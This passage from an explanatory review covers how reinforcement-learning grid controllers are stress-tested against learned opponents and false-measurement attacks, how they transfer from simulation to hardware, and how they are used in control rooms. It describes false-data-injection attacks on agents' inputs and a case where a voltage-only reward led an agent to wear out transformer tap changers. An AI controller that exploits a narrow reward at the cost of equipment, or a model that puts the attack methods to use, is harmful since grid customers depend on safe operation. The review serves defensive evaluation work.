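Training with random disconnections helped the agent slightly against random disconnections but not against the learned opponent. Training with the learned opponent helped in every test. The agent then completed every scenario in calm conditions and survived seven times as long against the learned opponent, though still only about 28 of 72 hours.

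The learned opponent stayed fixed during this extra training, so a new opponent trained against the improved agent might find different weaknesses. Pan and colleagues left this for future work, partly because earlier research had found that training both sides in turn was slow and did not make agents more robust.

Baidu's agent is another example, since having the contest's own opponent for training did not protect it from the learned one.

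The pattern is similar with false measurements. Chung and Zhang trained one agent against the single-step attack and another against the refined attack, then tested both agents on each attack. The first agent had no voltage violations under the single-step attack and 257 under the refined one, compared with 5,437 for an agent without such training. The second agent had none under either. Training on a weak attack thus prevented most of the violations from a stronger one, a better result than Pan and colleagues got with random opponents. But the two attacks are similar, since they use the same derivatives and the same limit on the size of the errors. The experiment does not show what would happen under a learned attack, or if a line tripped while the readings were false.

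Developers can also use an adversary that keeps changing its attacks. Chen, Nguyen and Hassanaly (2024), in *Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Proactive False Data Injection Detection*, trained a program to detect and locate false data sent to solar and battery inverters, using an adversary that continually produced new attacks. The resulting detector outperformed one trained on a fixed set of examples.

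*Graph-Enhanced Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Agents for Efficient Power Grid Topological Control* (2025) reports that agents trained with an opponent earned lower rewards, but that the rewards varied less between training runs. It interprets the lower variation as a sign of more robust policies. The lower variation could equally mean that all the runs did about equally badly on a harder task. Only a test against unfamiliar opponents could distinguish between these explanations.

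*Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) proposes a common set of adversarial tests for power systems, robots and other critical systems, including corrupted inputs and degraded sensors. Shared tests would make results comparable, but developers would soon train against any public opponents, so an outside laboratory could keep some private. In the United States, Idaho National Laboratory's *TAIGR* (Testing for AI Grid Resilience) initiative could be suitable for this role.

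### Defences outside the policy

Some defences leave the policy unchanged and check its inputs or outputs. Wan and colleagues (2022) found in *Exploring the Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Emergency Control* that false observations could stop an emergency controller from restoring a grid to a stable state. Their defence corrects observations based on how far each state is from the previous one. This is better suited to sudden false readings than to gradual ones. A real short circuit also makes measurements jump, so the filter has to avoid correcting true readings when they matter most.

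*FLARE* (2026) tests a guard that checks agents' proposed actions, as a runtime shield does. The agents are language models with 3 to 24 billion parameters that restore power on a local grid from degraded observations. The guard rejected 15,706 proposals, of which 15,142 would have been unsafe, and no unsafe action reached the simulated grid. Giving the models the true state of the grid changed their average regret, a measure of how far their choices fell short of the best ones, by at most 0.045. Removing one model's memory raised its regret by 0.514. Bad data therefore seems to explain little of the models' poor choices. Such a guard needs better information than the agent has, because one that relied on the same false measurements could approve the same mistakes.

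Other recent work accounts for suspected attacks or severe outages during training. *Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning based Topology-Agnostic Defense for Virtual Power Plants* (2026) penalises an agent for using devices that are likely to be under attack. *Real time resilient power system operation with defender attacker* (2026) reports that its method sheds less load than other learned and conventional methods when grids with 30 and 118 buses lose one, two or three components.

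### What the attacker can reach and hide

A real attacker may not be able to cause the failures found in these tests. Chung and Zhang give their attacker complete access to the agent's neural network. Pan and colleagues do the same in their main tests, as an upper limit on the attacker's strength, and acknowledge that it may be unrealistic. Chen, Arnold and colleagues assume a weaker attacker, who can observe and alter the agent's inputs and see how it responds to trial inputs. They call this realistic, although an outsider would find it hard to run repeated trials on software inside a control room. Testers do have full access to the controller, and they have good reason to use it, since passing against a stronger attacker is better evidence of robustness.

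The assumptions about detection are harder to defend. Transmission system operators compare measurements with one another before relying on them. In the two-line example, readings of 90 MW on both lines would contradict a city meter showing 150 MW. Most perturbation tests model this check only as a limit on the size of each error. Chen, Arnold and colleagues assume that changes within 5% would go unnoticed. The INESC TEC study used 10%, a threshold taken from *Vulnerability Assessment of Deep Reinforcement Learning Models for Power System Topology Optimization* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2021). Even small errors can make measurements contradict each other, so a size limit alone probably overstates what an attacker could do unnoticed.

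Chung and Zhang's limit is even looser. They let each voltage reading be wrong by up to 0.1, apparently in per unit, when the grid's entire permitted range is 0.95 to 1.05. A normal voltage of 1.00 could appear as 0.90, which would set off an alarm in most control rooms.

Chen, Arnold and colleagues suggest that the attacker can also represent the worst possible accidental measurement error. If sensor errors are independent, the worst pattern is too unlikely to matter, as the example with 400 measurements shows. A shared fault, such as a calibration mistake that shifts many readings the same way, is more plausible, and testers could simulate it directly.

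An attacker who can falsify dozens of measurements or open lines at will could also harm a grid that has no learned controller. The controller's added risk is the difference between the harm with it and the harm without it, so a test should also run the same attack against whatever operates the grid now, including its human operators.

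## Model errors, digital twins and hardware tests

In most experiments so far, researchers tested an agent in the same simulator they had trained it in. Errors in the simulator did not hurt the agent's performance, because the test contained the same errors. A real grid always differs somewhat from its model, so testers also have to measure how much performance a controller loses when the model is wrong.

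### The sim-to-real gap

Da, Turnau and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL*, define the sim-to-real gap of a policy π as

G(π) = ψ(π, simulator) − ψ(π, real system),

where ψ is any measure of performance, calculated the same way in both places. If an agent completes 98% of weeks in simulation and 90% on the real grid, the gap is eight percentage points.

A poor controller can have no gap, as when an agent completes 40% of weeks both in simulation and on the real grid. *Provable Sim-to-real Transfer in Continuous Domain with Partial Observations* (2022) instead measures how far a policy falls short of the best possible one for the real system. If the best possible controller could complete 91% of the real weeks, the agent that completes 90% is only one point short, and most of its eight-point drop comes from the real grid being harder to run. Researchers cannot calculate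 the gap or the shortfall until the controller has run on the real system, so they usually use a second simulator or a laboratory in its place.

Da and colleagues trace the gap to four parts of the learning problem. On a grid, they would look like this:

- Observations differ when real sensors are noisy, slow or missing.
- Actions differ when a command takes effect late, or when equipment can move only in fixed steps.
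- Grid physics differ when the same action in the same state has another result, for example because the model has the wrong data for a line.
- Rewards differ when the training reward leaves out something the operator cares about, such as wear on equipment.

In *Sim2Signal*, Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) trained traffic-light agents on ten road networks, then changed one of the four parts at a time in a second simulated environment. Every kind of change made the agents perform worse, and delayed actions had the largest effect. The agents made a decision every 10 seconds, but it took effect 20 to 60 seconds later, or two to six decisions late. A grid agent that decides every five minutes would need a delay of at least ten minutes to be that far behind. An agent that sheds load in an emergency could fall that far behind with a delay of only seconds, so delay tests probably matter most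 for fast controllers.

### A wrong line reactance

Suppose that the two 100 MW lines in the two-line example together carry 190 MW instead of 150 MW. Power divides between them in inverse proportion to their reactance, which measures how strongly a line opposes alternating current. The model gives both lines the same reactance and so predicts 95 MW on each. In reality, one line's reactance is 20% lower. Its share of the power is

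1/0.8 ÷ (1/0.8 + 1) = 0.556,

so it carries about 106 MW and is overloaded, while the other line carries 84 MW. The pair can safely deliver only 180 MW, rather than the 200 MW that the model suggests.

A meter on the line would show the overload, and an agent that reads the meter could respond. The error is more dangerous when a controller has to predict a future flow. If an agent proposes raising the total from 170 to 190 MW, a runtime shield with Malik's 98% threshold would predict 95% loading and allow the action.

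Whether the line overloads depends on the size of the error. If the true reactance were 8% lower, the line would carry 99 MW and stay just within its limit. If it were 20% lower and the other line's reactance were 20% higher, the line would carry 114 MW.

### The ISO New England study

In *Implementing Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Grid Voltage Control in Real-World Power Systems*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained agents on models with errors of about these sizes. The researchers, from New Mexico State University and ISO New England (which operates the transmission grid in six US states), wanted to answer the questions a system operator would ask before using such an agent. The agents had to bring voltages back to between 0.95 and 1.05 per unit in as few rounds of adjustment as possible.

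For the tests of model error, they used grids with 14 and 200 buses and trained agents on four versions of each:

- the correct model
- a model with an 8% error in the impedance of one line (impedance combines reactance and resistance)
- a model with a 20% error in the impedance of one line
- a model with random errors of up to 20%, in either direction, on every line

Each comparison had 10,000 training episodes and 5,000 test episodes, and all the tests used the correct model. Agents trained with DDPG, an RL method for continuous settings such as voltages, came close to the best possible result in every case and usually corrected the voltages in a single round. When Shi and colleagues also rewarded the agents for reducing energy losses, training on the wrong models had some effect on the losses but little on voltage control.

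They then tested line outages by disconnecting the ten most heavily loaded lines on the 200-bus grid. They also used ISO New England's own model, which has about 21,000 buses, 24,000 branches and 19,000 circuit breakers. Merging points separated only by breakers reduced the model to about 1,200 buses and 3,400 branches. They trained an agent on 20 outages of one or two components, then tested it on ten new outages in 5,000 scenarios. It corrected the voltages in one round every time.

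Shi and colleagues conclude that the agents' performance despite model errors proves "their suitability for real-world power grid management". The evidence falls well short of proof, mainly because the "real" grid was also a simulation. It used the same kind of steady-state physics as the training model, and the tests added no delays or faulty measurements. The tests therefore covered only part of one of the four sources of the gap.

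Voltage control is also fairly tolerant of this kind of error. The agents set the voltage at the generators directly, so a wrong impedance mostly affects the voltage at points between them, and the permitted range is fairly wide. A 20% error was enough to overload a line in the two-line example, but the study does not report line loading.

The researchers used the ISO New England model only with correct line data, so no agent faced both a wrong model and an unfamiliar outage on that grid. The 5,000 scenarios without a failure put the failure rate below 0.06%, but only for those ten outages. The researchers picked the ten for variety and difficulty, and even if they had drawn them at random, ten successes would only show that the agent fails on fewer than about 26% of all possible outages.

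It is also unclear how much the agent contributed. In some of the ISO New England scenarios, disconnecting the line removed the voltage problem before the agent did anything, and the study does not compare the agent with taking no action or with a conventional controller.

A further experiment shows how a reward can omit equipment wear. On the 200-bus grid, agents could adjust the tap changers on 17 transformers. These mechanical switches alter a transformer's voltage ratio and wear out with use. One agent, rewarded only for fixing the voltage, moved at least 14 of them in each of 10,000 test cases, a problem that the voltage results alone would not have revealed. After Shi and colleagues added a strong enough reward for leaving equipment alone, a new version never moved more than 11.

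### What hardware adds

A hardware-in-the-loop test can include delays, noise and device limits that a model leaves out. In some tests, the real equipment exchanges only data with the simulated grid. In a power hardware-in-the-loop test, an amplifier turns the simulated voltage into a real voltage, so a physical inverter or battery can exchange power with the simulated grid.

"Hardware" means different things in these three studies. Mukherjee, Hossain and colleagues (2023), in *Resilient Control of Networked Microgrids using Vertical Federated Reinforcement Learning*, moved agents that counter cyberattacks to a real-time platform. *Reactive Power Control of a Converter in a Hardware-Based Environment* (2022), from the German Aerospace Center, used an agent to steady the voltage at one point in a local grid. Yang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Free DRL Control for Power Inverters*,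 ran a learned controller on a physical inverter.

| Study | Real in the test | Simulated in the test | Where the tested agent trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mukherjee and colleagues | Real-time computer and data link | Grid, inverters and their controls | Another simulator |
| *Reactive Power Control of a Converter in a Hardware-Based Environment* | Two 30 kVA power amplifiers | Local grid with ten connection points | On the hardware |
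| Yang and colleagues | Kilowatt-scale inverter and its load | No wider grid | In simulation |

The microgrid study used a 123-bus grid of three connected microgrids. An attacker changed the voltage settings of inverters, and agents added corrections to restore the voltage. The agents trained against seven attack scenarios in an electromechanical simulator. The researchers then connected the agents to an EMT simulation with a time step of 50 microseconds, using an ordinary network protocol to carry measurements and commands.

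The most severe attack hit the main inverter in all three microgrids. The inverters lost stability without the agents, but voltages stayed within bounds when the agents were active. This is useful evidence that the policies did not depend on the simplified physics of the training simulator. However, Mukherjee and colleagues used the same generator and inverter models in both simulators, so the test does not show how the policies would handle wrong parameters. They also show the result for only two attack patterns and do not report the same performance measure in both simulators, so the size of the performance gap between the simulators remains unknown.

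At the German Aerospace Center, one amplifier reproduced the voltage of a simulated 400-volt grid, and another played the part of a converter feeding in solar power. Once a second, the agent chose how much reactive power to inject. Reactive power does no useful work, but it raises or lowers the local voltage. The hardware differed from the software model in three ways:

- Holding the voltage at its nominal value took between −4.5 and 6.5 kvar (the unit of reactive power), compared with −3 to 4.6 in software. This is about 50% more.
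- The voltage responded to a change in power after seven half-second steps instead of five.
- Feeding in 3 kW raised the voltage to more than 1.006 per unit, compared with about 1.004 in software.

The agent had to keep the voltage within 0.005 per unit of its nominal value. It always did so in software but sometimes missed in hardware, mostly when the converter was feeding in little power. These misses would not endanger a real grid, where the permitted band is 20 times as wide. None of the load changes in the experiment would have pushed the voltage outside that wider band, even with no controller.

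The researchers suspect that capacitors in the amplifiers caused the need for extra reactive power. If so, some of the difference comes from the test equipment and might not appear with an ordinary solar inverter. They also trained a separate agent on the hardware, for just under three hours, instead of transferring the software agent, so the experiment measures how the equipment differs from its model but not how much performance a policy loses in transfer. An agent that had learned how much reactive power the software model needs would supply only about two thirds of what the hardware needs, unless it used the voltage readings to correct itself.

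Yang and colleagues moved a policy from simulation to a real inverter. An inverter's controller has to act within microseconds, which is too fast for a large neural network on cheap hardware. They therefore trained a large network in simulation and then trained a small one to imitate it, a method called policy distillation. Most of the examples came from steady operation, so they gave more weight to moments of rapid change. On the inverter, the small network responded faster to sudden changes than traditional controllers and was less sensitive to changes in component values.

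The network that ran on the inverter differed from the one that had learned by trial and error, so it would need its own simulated stress tests. Because the inverter supplied its load alone, the experiment could not show how several such inverters would affect one another on a shared grid.

None of these three studies included tests on a live grid. *OptiQU* (Hammermeister, Tönges and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan to take a voltage controller in Germany from simulation to a laboratory with real solar inverters, chargers and batteries, and then to field tests with two distribution companies. The laboratory also imitates the communication links, and local devices keep working under fallback settings if a link fails. This controller uses optimisation instead of learning, and the paper has no test results yet, but engineers could take a learned controller through the same stages.

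### Calibrating a digital twin

A laboratory can include only a few devices, so testers rely on a model for the rest of the grid. A digital twin is useful only to the extent that it matches the grid it represents.

Current measurements tell the twin which lines are in service and how much power they carry. They do not necessarily correct its parameters, such as how quickly a generator reacts. For these, engineers use recorded disturbances, in a procedure called event playback. Mukherjee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Learning-Based Augmentation and Adaptation for Grid Sim-to-Real Model Discrepancy*, describe the main steps:

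1. Sensors called phasor measurement units take synchronised readings of voltage and current many times a second, and so record how the grid responds to a disturbance.
2. Engineers give the model the same starting flows, line arrangement and control settings.
3. They replay the disturbance in the model and compare its response with the recording.
4. They adjust the parameters to reduce the difference, or train a program to predict the difference and add it to the model's output.
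5. They check the new version against other recorded disturbances that they did not use for the adjustment.

Engineers have to keep updating a digital twin because the grid changes. *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026), a survey that covers the control of particle accelerators, distinguishes between simulators that were wrong from the start and those that become wrong as the machine drifts. A grid model can become wrong in the same way when a company connects new inverters or a manufacturer changes the inverters' software. After each update to the twin, engineers should rerun the stress tests on any controller that passed them in the old version.

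### Why normal days are not enough

A twin can match every measurement on a normal day and still be badly wrong about an emergency. A simple equation for a generator shows why:

M dω/dt = P(in) − P(out) − D(ω − ω₀).

Here ω is the generator's speed, which sets its frequency, and ω₀ is the normal speed. M is the inertia, which resists changes in speed, D is the damping, which reduces oscillations, and P is power. On a calm day, the speed hardly changes and stays close to normal, so the terms with M and D are close to zero. The equation then reduces to P(in) = P(out) for any inertia and damping, so months of such data would not reveal a mistake in either.

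When a large power plant fails, the grid's frequency initially falls at a rate inversely proportional to the grid's inertia, M. In one of Mukherjee and colleagues' examples, the operator's model has an inertia of 1.2 but the grid has 0.7, so the frequency would initially fall 1.7 times as fast as the model predicts. An emergency agent trained on that model would have much less time to act than it had in training.

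Normal days do reveal some errors. In the two-line example, even at a total flow of 100 MW, the meters would show 56 and 44 MW instead of 50 on each line. Agreement between the model and measurements on ordinary days is therefore good evidence about line data but poor evidence about anything that matters only in a disturbance. Suppose a solar plant disconnects when the voltage falls below 0.85 per unit, but its model disconnects at 0.70. The two behave identically until the voltage falls below 0.85, when the real plant disconnects while the simulated one stays connected and helps the grid recover.

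Mukherjee and colleagues note that NERC, the body responsible for grid reliability in North America, has reported oscillations that simulation models did not always reproduce. They tested a learned correction on a simulated 68-bus grid whose true inertia, damping and inverter settings differed from the operator's model. After training on 1,000 disturbances, the best version reduced the overall prediction error by 88%. When the grid's parameters changed again, another version reduced the error by 85% using only 50 new disturbances.

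Those numbers are promising, but every disturbance was a sudden change in load, so the experiment gives no evidence about short circuits or storms. A real grid might also take a long time to produce 50 useful recordings. Stress testing adds another difficulty because the correction needs the first second of measured differences between the model and the grid before it can predict the rest. It can help forecast an event that has already started, but a hypothetical blackout has no such measurements.

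### Domain randomisation

When engineers know a parameter only roughly, they can train the agent on a range of values. In domain randomisation, the simulator draws new parameters ξ for each episode from a chosen distribution Ξ, and training looks for the policy π that maximises

E[ J(π, ξ) ], with ξ drawn from Ξ,

where J is the expected total reward on a grid with parameters ξ. The result is good on average over the range, which does not guarantee that it is safe for every value in it.

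Staying safe across the whole range reduces how much power the agent can send. Suppose that each line in the two-line example could have a reactance up to 20% above or below the model's value. The worst combination puts 60% of the power on one line. An agent that has to fix the total flow in advance and avoid overloads in every case can therefore send only 167 MW. The actual pair of lines could carry 180 MW, so the uncertainty reduces the flow by 13 MW.

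Choosing the range is difficult. *Shaping Laser Pulses with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that a policy trained on too narrow a range may fail outside it, while too wide a range reduces performance. Da and colleagues add that heavy randomisation can make training unstable, so some researchers widen the range gradually.

The method has worked on real machines outside the power sector. *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* cites two studies in which agents moved from simulation to real particle accelerators with little or no further training. The evidence from power grids is weaker. The closest is from Shi and colleagues, who trained agents with random errors on every line. Those agents did well, but agents trained on the correct model did too, so the study can't show that randomisation helped.

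Randomisation can also cover only the errors that someone thought to include. The theory in *Provable Sim-to-real Transfer in Continuous Domain with Partial Observations* assumes that the real system is one of the simulated ones. Randomising line reactances, however widely, would not expose an agent to the 190 Hz oscillation that Bürgel and colleagues found, because an electromechanical simulator can't produce it.

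Rafi and colleagues compared 18 ways of reducing the gap for traffic lights. Methods that estimated what had changed, for example by predicting the traffic when a delayed action would take effect, generally did better than randomisation. Except on problems with actions, a method that helped on one road network could fail on another, and sometimes every method made the agent worse. A grid operator would therefore have to test the method as well as the original agent.

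### Fine-tuning and online adaptation

Engineers can continue an agent's training with a small amount of data from the real grid instead of preparing it for every possible grid. This is called fine-tuning, or online adaptation if the agent keeps learning while in use. Meta-learning speeds up this process by first training the agent on many related tasks, so that it needs only a few examples of a new one.

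*Stochastic Dynamic Power Dispatch with High Generalization and Few-Shot Adaption* (2024) tested meta-learning in a simulator from a State Grid of China contest, built on a year of operating data from an actual grid. In one scenario where mistakes could bring down the system, the agent found a workable solution after one more round of interaction with the simulator. On a real grid, a failed attempt during that round could cause a blackout.

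Letting a controller keep learning after deployment is easier to justify where its mistakes do little harm. In energy storage, for example, an owner whose battery charges at the wrong time usually just pays more for electricity. *Meta-RL with Shared Representations Enables Fast Adaptation in Energy Systems* (2026) trained an agent to manage such storage. On a new task, the agent ran about five distinct charging cycles after 15 updates and about 15 after 30 updates, while an ordinary pretrained agent adapted much less.

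If a controller could black out customers, engineers can adjust it away from the grid. They can update the digital twin with new measurements, retrain the agent there, repeat the stress tests and then install the new policy with learning switched off. This is too slow for a change that happens during a storm, so the controller would still need a tested fallback for conditions that the twin does not match.

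## Trials and use in control rooms

A digital twin can represent the grid, but a control room also has late data, wrong forecasts and people who decide whether to follow the software. A few transmission system operators have brought learned or AI-based tools into their control rooms, and most of these tools only advise. The one that clearly acts on its own buys balancing energy, where an ordinary mistake probably costs money rather than causing a blackout.

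### Steps from the simulator to the grid

Engineers usually give a new controller more responsibility in stages:

1. In a replay, they run the controller on recorded days and compare its choices with what operators did.
2. In shadow mode, the controller runs on live data without being able to act.
3. In decision support, it recommends actions and an operator decides.
4. Under limited authority, it acts alone within set bounds, such as certain devices or a maximum change per step.

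Once people rely on the controller, it needs a fallback, such as fixed settings, a conventional controller or the operator. The fallback takes over when data stop arriving or an action fails a safety check. Engineers have to test the fallback too, because it is used when something has already gone wrong.

The German project report *InnOpTEM* describes a test of a topology optimisation program on recorded data from 2022 and 2025. The developers consulted planners and operators from Germany's four transmission system operators, then ran the program at one of them, Amprion. The results suggested that Amprion could have used less redispatch. However, the program left out some operating constraints because they were too complex or the data were missing, so some of its solutions may have been unusable.

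Shadow mode adds the delays and gaps of live data, which can be missing from a cleaned archive. But in both shadow mode and replay, the grid follows the operator's decisions, so engineers can't observe the effect of the controller's. Suppose one line in the two-line example trips and the operator redispatches 50 MW, while the controller would have switched in another route. The meters show only that the redispatch worked. Engineers need a simulator to estimate what the switch would have done, so the simulator's errors affect the test again.

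Agreement with operators is a poor measure of a controller's skill. If operators leave the grid alone in 98% of five-minute steps, a program that never does anything agrees with them 98% of the time. Most of the information about skill comes from the few steps in which operators acted, or in which the controller would have acted and they did not.

### Five tools and their authority

*On Training Effective Reinforcement Learning Agents for Real-time Power Grid Operation*, by Diao, Shi and colleagues, describes a voltage-control prototype at State Grid's company in Jiangsu, a province in eastern China. *Utilization of artificial intelligence for voltage and reactive power control* (Fukuzawa, 2026) reports on a system at Chubu Electric Power Grid in Japan. *GridOptions Tool*, by Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, presents software that the Dutch operator TenneT uses to plan for congestion (overloaded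 lines). Swissgrid's *Optimizer Autopilot* describes the Swiss operator's tool for buying balancing energy, and LF Energy's *AINETUS* covers an open-source assistant for control rooms.

| Tool | Acts or advises | Uses RL | Testing before use | Main result reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiangsu prototype | Unclear | Yes | Snapshots of the real grid | Decisions in under 20 ms |
| Chubu voltage control | Assists operators | No, imitates calculated settings | Unclear | Optimal voltage control |
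| GridOptions | Advises | No, uses search | Past days, reviewed with operators | Loading of congested lines often 10–20% lower |
| Swissgrid's Optimizer Autopilot | Acts | Unclear | An advisory version | €20 million saved |
| AINETUS | Designed to advise | Yes | Grid2Op simulations | None from a control room |

All five accounts come from organisations that built or use the tools. None is an independent evaluation.

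### Voltage control in China and Japan

The Jiangsu prototype exchanged data every five minutes with the control centre's energy management system, the software that operators use to monitor and control the grid. Its agents were supposed to keep voltages within limits and reduce energy losses without overloading lines. The researchers trained them offline with soft actor-critic, a reinforcement learning method that encourages agents to keep trying varied actions, and then updated them periodically with newer data. The count of failure-free days restarts after each update because the update changes the agents.

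Diao and colleagues base their claim of effectiveness on many numerical studies with snapshots of the actual grid. Real snapshots are better evidence than synthetic demand, but a numerical study still calculates the effect of each action in a model, so it does not show that the agents' settings reached real equipment or that voltages responded as predicted. "Deployed" here means at least that the software ran in the control centre with a live data link. Later reports of routine use are hard to find. The response time of under 20 milliseconds matters little when a decision is due only every five minutes.

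Another experiment with Chinese operating data shows why engineers should check every limit before using a controller. *Coordinated Frequency Control through Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) trained agents to correct frequency problems on the East China grid by adjusting power plants. Three of the agents solved every frequency problem in the test, but lines remained overloaded in 68, 86 and 16 cases, which the frequency results alone would not have shown.

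Chubu's system has been in operation since 16 May 2023. Engineers took a year of past grid data and calculated the best settings for transformers, generators and devices that supply reactive power. They then trained AI models to reproduce those settings from the grid's measurements. These models are learned controllers, although they did not learn by trial and error. They are easier to test than an RL agent because engineers can calculate the best settings for any new day and compare them with the model's. The models could still perform poorly on a grid layout that never occurred in the training year.

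Fukuzawa concludes from the operating results that operators can achieve optimal voltage control with the AI's help. These results are probably the strongest evidence here that a learned voltage controller can be useful in daily work, but they don't show how the models would respond to a major disturbance.

### Automatic energy purchases at Swissgrid

When generation and consumption in Switzerland don't match, Swissgrid pays power plants and other suppliers to produce more or less. It calls this control energy. Its tool forecasts how much of it the grid will need, chooses the cheapest suitable offers and activates them without prior approval. The tool normally uses a slower reserve, which operators previously activated by hand, and keeps the faster automatic reserve for critical situations.

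According to Steiner, in *Artificial intelligence in grid operations*, the tool grew out of several master's theses and at first gave operators advice. Operators were sceptical of the first prototype and hardly used it, partly because it took too much time, so Swissgrid brought in interns to help run it in the control centre. The company then decided to automate it fully and put it into operation between January and May 2025. Operators still check the results regularly, but they do so after the tool has acted.

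As that history shows, an advisory tool produces little evidence if nobody has time to consult it, however long it is available. The switch to automatic operation also came before summer, when solar output is highest, although the advisory version may have run through an earlier summer.

Swissgrid (2026) found that activations of secondary control energy, the faster automatic reserve, were 22% lower in the first ten months of 2025 than in the same period of 2024. It credits the AI tool with part of the fall. Market participants had also improved their solar forecasts, which reduced the need for control energy. Because the tool is designed to use the slower reserve first, some of the fall may be a shift to that reserve.

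The cost figure is more relevant because it should count both reserves. Swissinfo reported in an article on Swissgrid's 2025 results that the company's AI software saved €20 million in control energy costs. That figure depends on an estimate of what operators would have bought without the tool. Swissgrid could measure the effect more reliably by switching the tool off on randomly chosen days and comparing costs.

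Balancing is a fairly forgiving task to give software authority over, because if the tool buys too little, the faster reserve can make up some of the difference and operators have a chance to notice. However, Swissgrid warns that large or persistent imbalances can endanger the grid. It next plans to extend the tool into a family of products that automate more of the process.

### Day-ahead planning at TenneT

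GridOptions works on a much slower timescale. In the evening, TenneT's operators check whether the next day's forecasts would break the N-1 rule, and the tool suggests topology actions that could help. Its first version covered nine substations in a congested part of the Dutch 110 kV grid. Viebahn and colleagues describe how it finds its suggestions:

1. It calculates line flows for all the relevant substation layouts at each time of day, with and without outages, using a fast linear approximation.
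2. It keeps layouts that stay within limits, preferring those that do so for many hours.
3. It searches for good sequences of layouts, giving different weights to line loading and the amount of switching.
4. It picks 20 to 30 varied plans and recalculates them in the full simulator that operators already use.
5. Operators compare the plans on a dashboard and choose one, or none.

In the first deployment, TenneT simplified this procedure. Calculating new plans every evening took too long, and operators would have had to study unfamiliar plans each day before trusting them. Engineers therefore ran the search on a large set of past days, discussed the results with operators and drew up a fixed shortlist. Each evening, the tool tested only the plans on that shortlist against the new forecast. TenneT planned to update the list about once a month.

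The plans often cut the calculated loading of congested lines by 10% to 20%, and they improved on the plans operators usually considered. Comparing these reductions with the actual flows on days when operators used a plan would show how much forecast errors mattered.

*Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making*, a thesis from Delft University of Technology, counts GridOptions among the first AI-based support tools in control rooms. It notes that operators still cannot discuss or correct the advice such tools give. In *Constraints for real world transmission topology optimization in transmission grids*, Westerbeck, Merz and colleagues (2026) describe a slower way to get that feedback. They showed operators proposed layouts and asked whether they would switch to them and, if not, why. The researchers, mostly from TenneT and the grid company Elia, turned the answers into constraints for the software.

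TenneT has since worked on a faster search, which also raises doubts about the need for RL here. In *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning*, Groeneveld, Muñoz and colleagues (2026) found every best trade-off among plans within set switching limits for a highly congested Dutch day. This took under three minutes once the line flows had been calculated. An evolutionary search, which improves plans through random changes, missed some plans that avoided all overloads with little switching. Groeneveld and colleagues caution that their linear model checks only line loading, not voltage, stability or protection.

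If an exact search takes minutes and operators can wait an hour, a learned controller's speed is little advantage. To be worth using, it would have to cover a much larger area or handle uncertain forecasts better than the search does.

### RL agents in simulated workflows

Fuxjäger, Kozak and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control*, tried an RL agent on both day-ahead planning and real-time advice. The researchers, from the Austrian company enliteAI, had won a Grid2Op contest in 2022 with this agent. They combined it with a program for redispatch and added a setting that controls how strongly it prefers switching. The planning test used about 245 congested days on a simulated grid with 118 substations and no opponent:

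| Plan | Overload remaining | Switching, relative to switching only | Redispatch, relative to redispatch only |
|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Redispatch only | 0.68% | 0% | 100% |
| Both, balanced | 0.39% | 57% | 20% |
| Both, preferring switching | 0.37% | 85% | 3% |
| Switching only | 5.20% | 100% | 0% |

Combining switching with redispatch removed slightly more of the overload than redispatch alone, with far less redispatch. The researchers expect smaller savings on a real grid, partly because operators might reject switching that brings little benefit.

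Fuxjäger and colleagues then tested what would happen if the forecast were wrong. They took the switching-only plans and changed the wind output, either by 10% across the grid or by 25% in opposite directions in the east and west. More than 75% of the actions still reduced congestion compared with doing nothing. A small share made overloads much worse, and they call some of these actions potentially disastrous. Redispatch might have corrected some of them, but the test did not include it.

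In the real-time version, the agent watches for an approaching overload, searches for solutions and gives the operator a ranked list in less than three seconds. The operator can simulate each solution before approving it. The researchers built a working demonstration in Grid2Op but did not measure whether operators chose well.

AI4REALNET, the EU project that developed the perturbation tests described earlier, is extending this approach. It runs from October 2023 to March 2027 with a budget of about €4 million. INESC TEC coordinates it, and RTE, TenneT and enliteAI are partners. According to CORDIS, the project studies three arrangements: full human control, people and AI learning from each other, and full AI control.

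AINETUS, the project's software for power grids, combines RL agents with an operator interface and programs that estimate how uncertain the advice is. One component tries to predict when an agent will fail, much as agents in the 2021 contest had to raise an alarm. Another project partner, the Politecnico di Milano, has worked on splitting the job among many agents. *Power Grid Control with Graph-Based Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (Fabrizio, Losapio and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which each low-level agent handles one power line and a manager coordinates them. The system beat a standard baseline, but only in the Grid2Op simulator.

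In early 2026, Bessa announced plans in *AINETUS* to connect the components in April on a virtual machine at RTE, a transmission system operator, with further releases up to March 2027. This is a step closer to a control room, but it is still a test environment. LF Energy, which hosts the software, lists it at the "sandbox" stage, the first for its projects. The software is currently used mainly for real-time advice on switching and redispatch, and voltage control and alarm management are planned.

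### How many tools are in use

"Deployed" can mean very different things when applied to these tools. Britain's National Energy System Operator (NESO) interviewed nine system operators and six software vendors about the deployment of topology optimisation. Its report, *Network Topology Optimisation* (2025), counts tools that are partly developed and operational at 13 transmission system operators, but concludes that current tools are "confined to test environments or limited control room support".

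Both statements can be true because, in most cases, a support team runs the program separately and passes its advice to the control room. NESO found no tool fully built into an operator's wider computer systems, and none that handled line limits, voltage and stability together, automatically and at scale.

The largest saving in the study, $100 million, came from a vendor's tool at MISO, which runs the grid in much of the central United States. This is good evidence for the value of switching lines more cleverly, but little evidence about learned controllers, which NESO found only a handful of operators beginning to introduce. NESO considers working practices around RL to be at a very early stage. It lists speed as an advantage of machine learning, and sensitivity to changes in the grid and to altered data among its drawbacks.

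NESO plans a first tool for line overloads by March 2028, if it gets the funding, and a complete one by 2036. Its study did not cover voltage control or balancing, so it does not contradict the reports from Chubu and Swissgrid.

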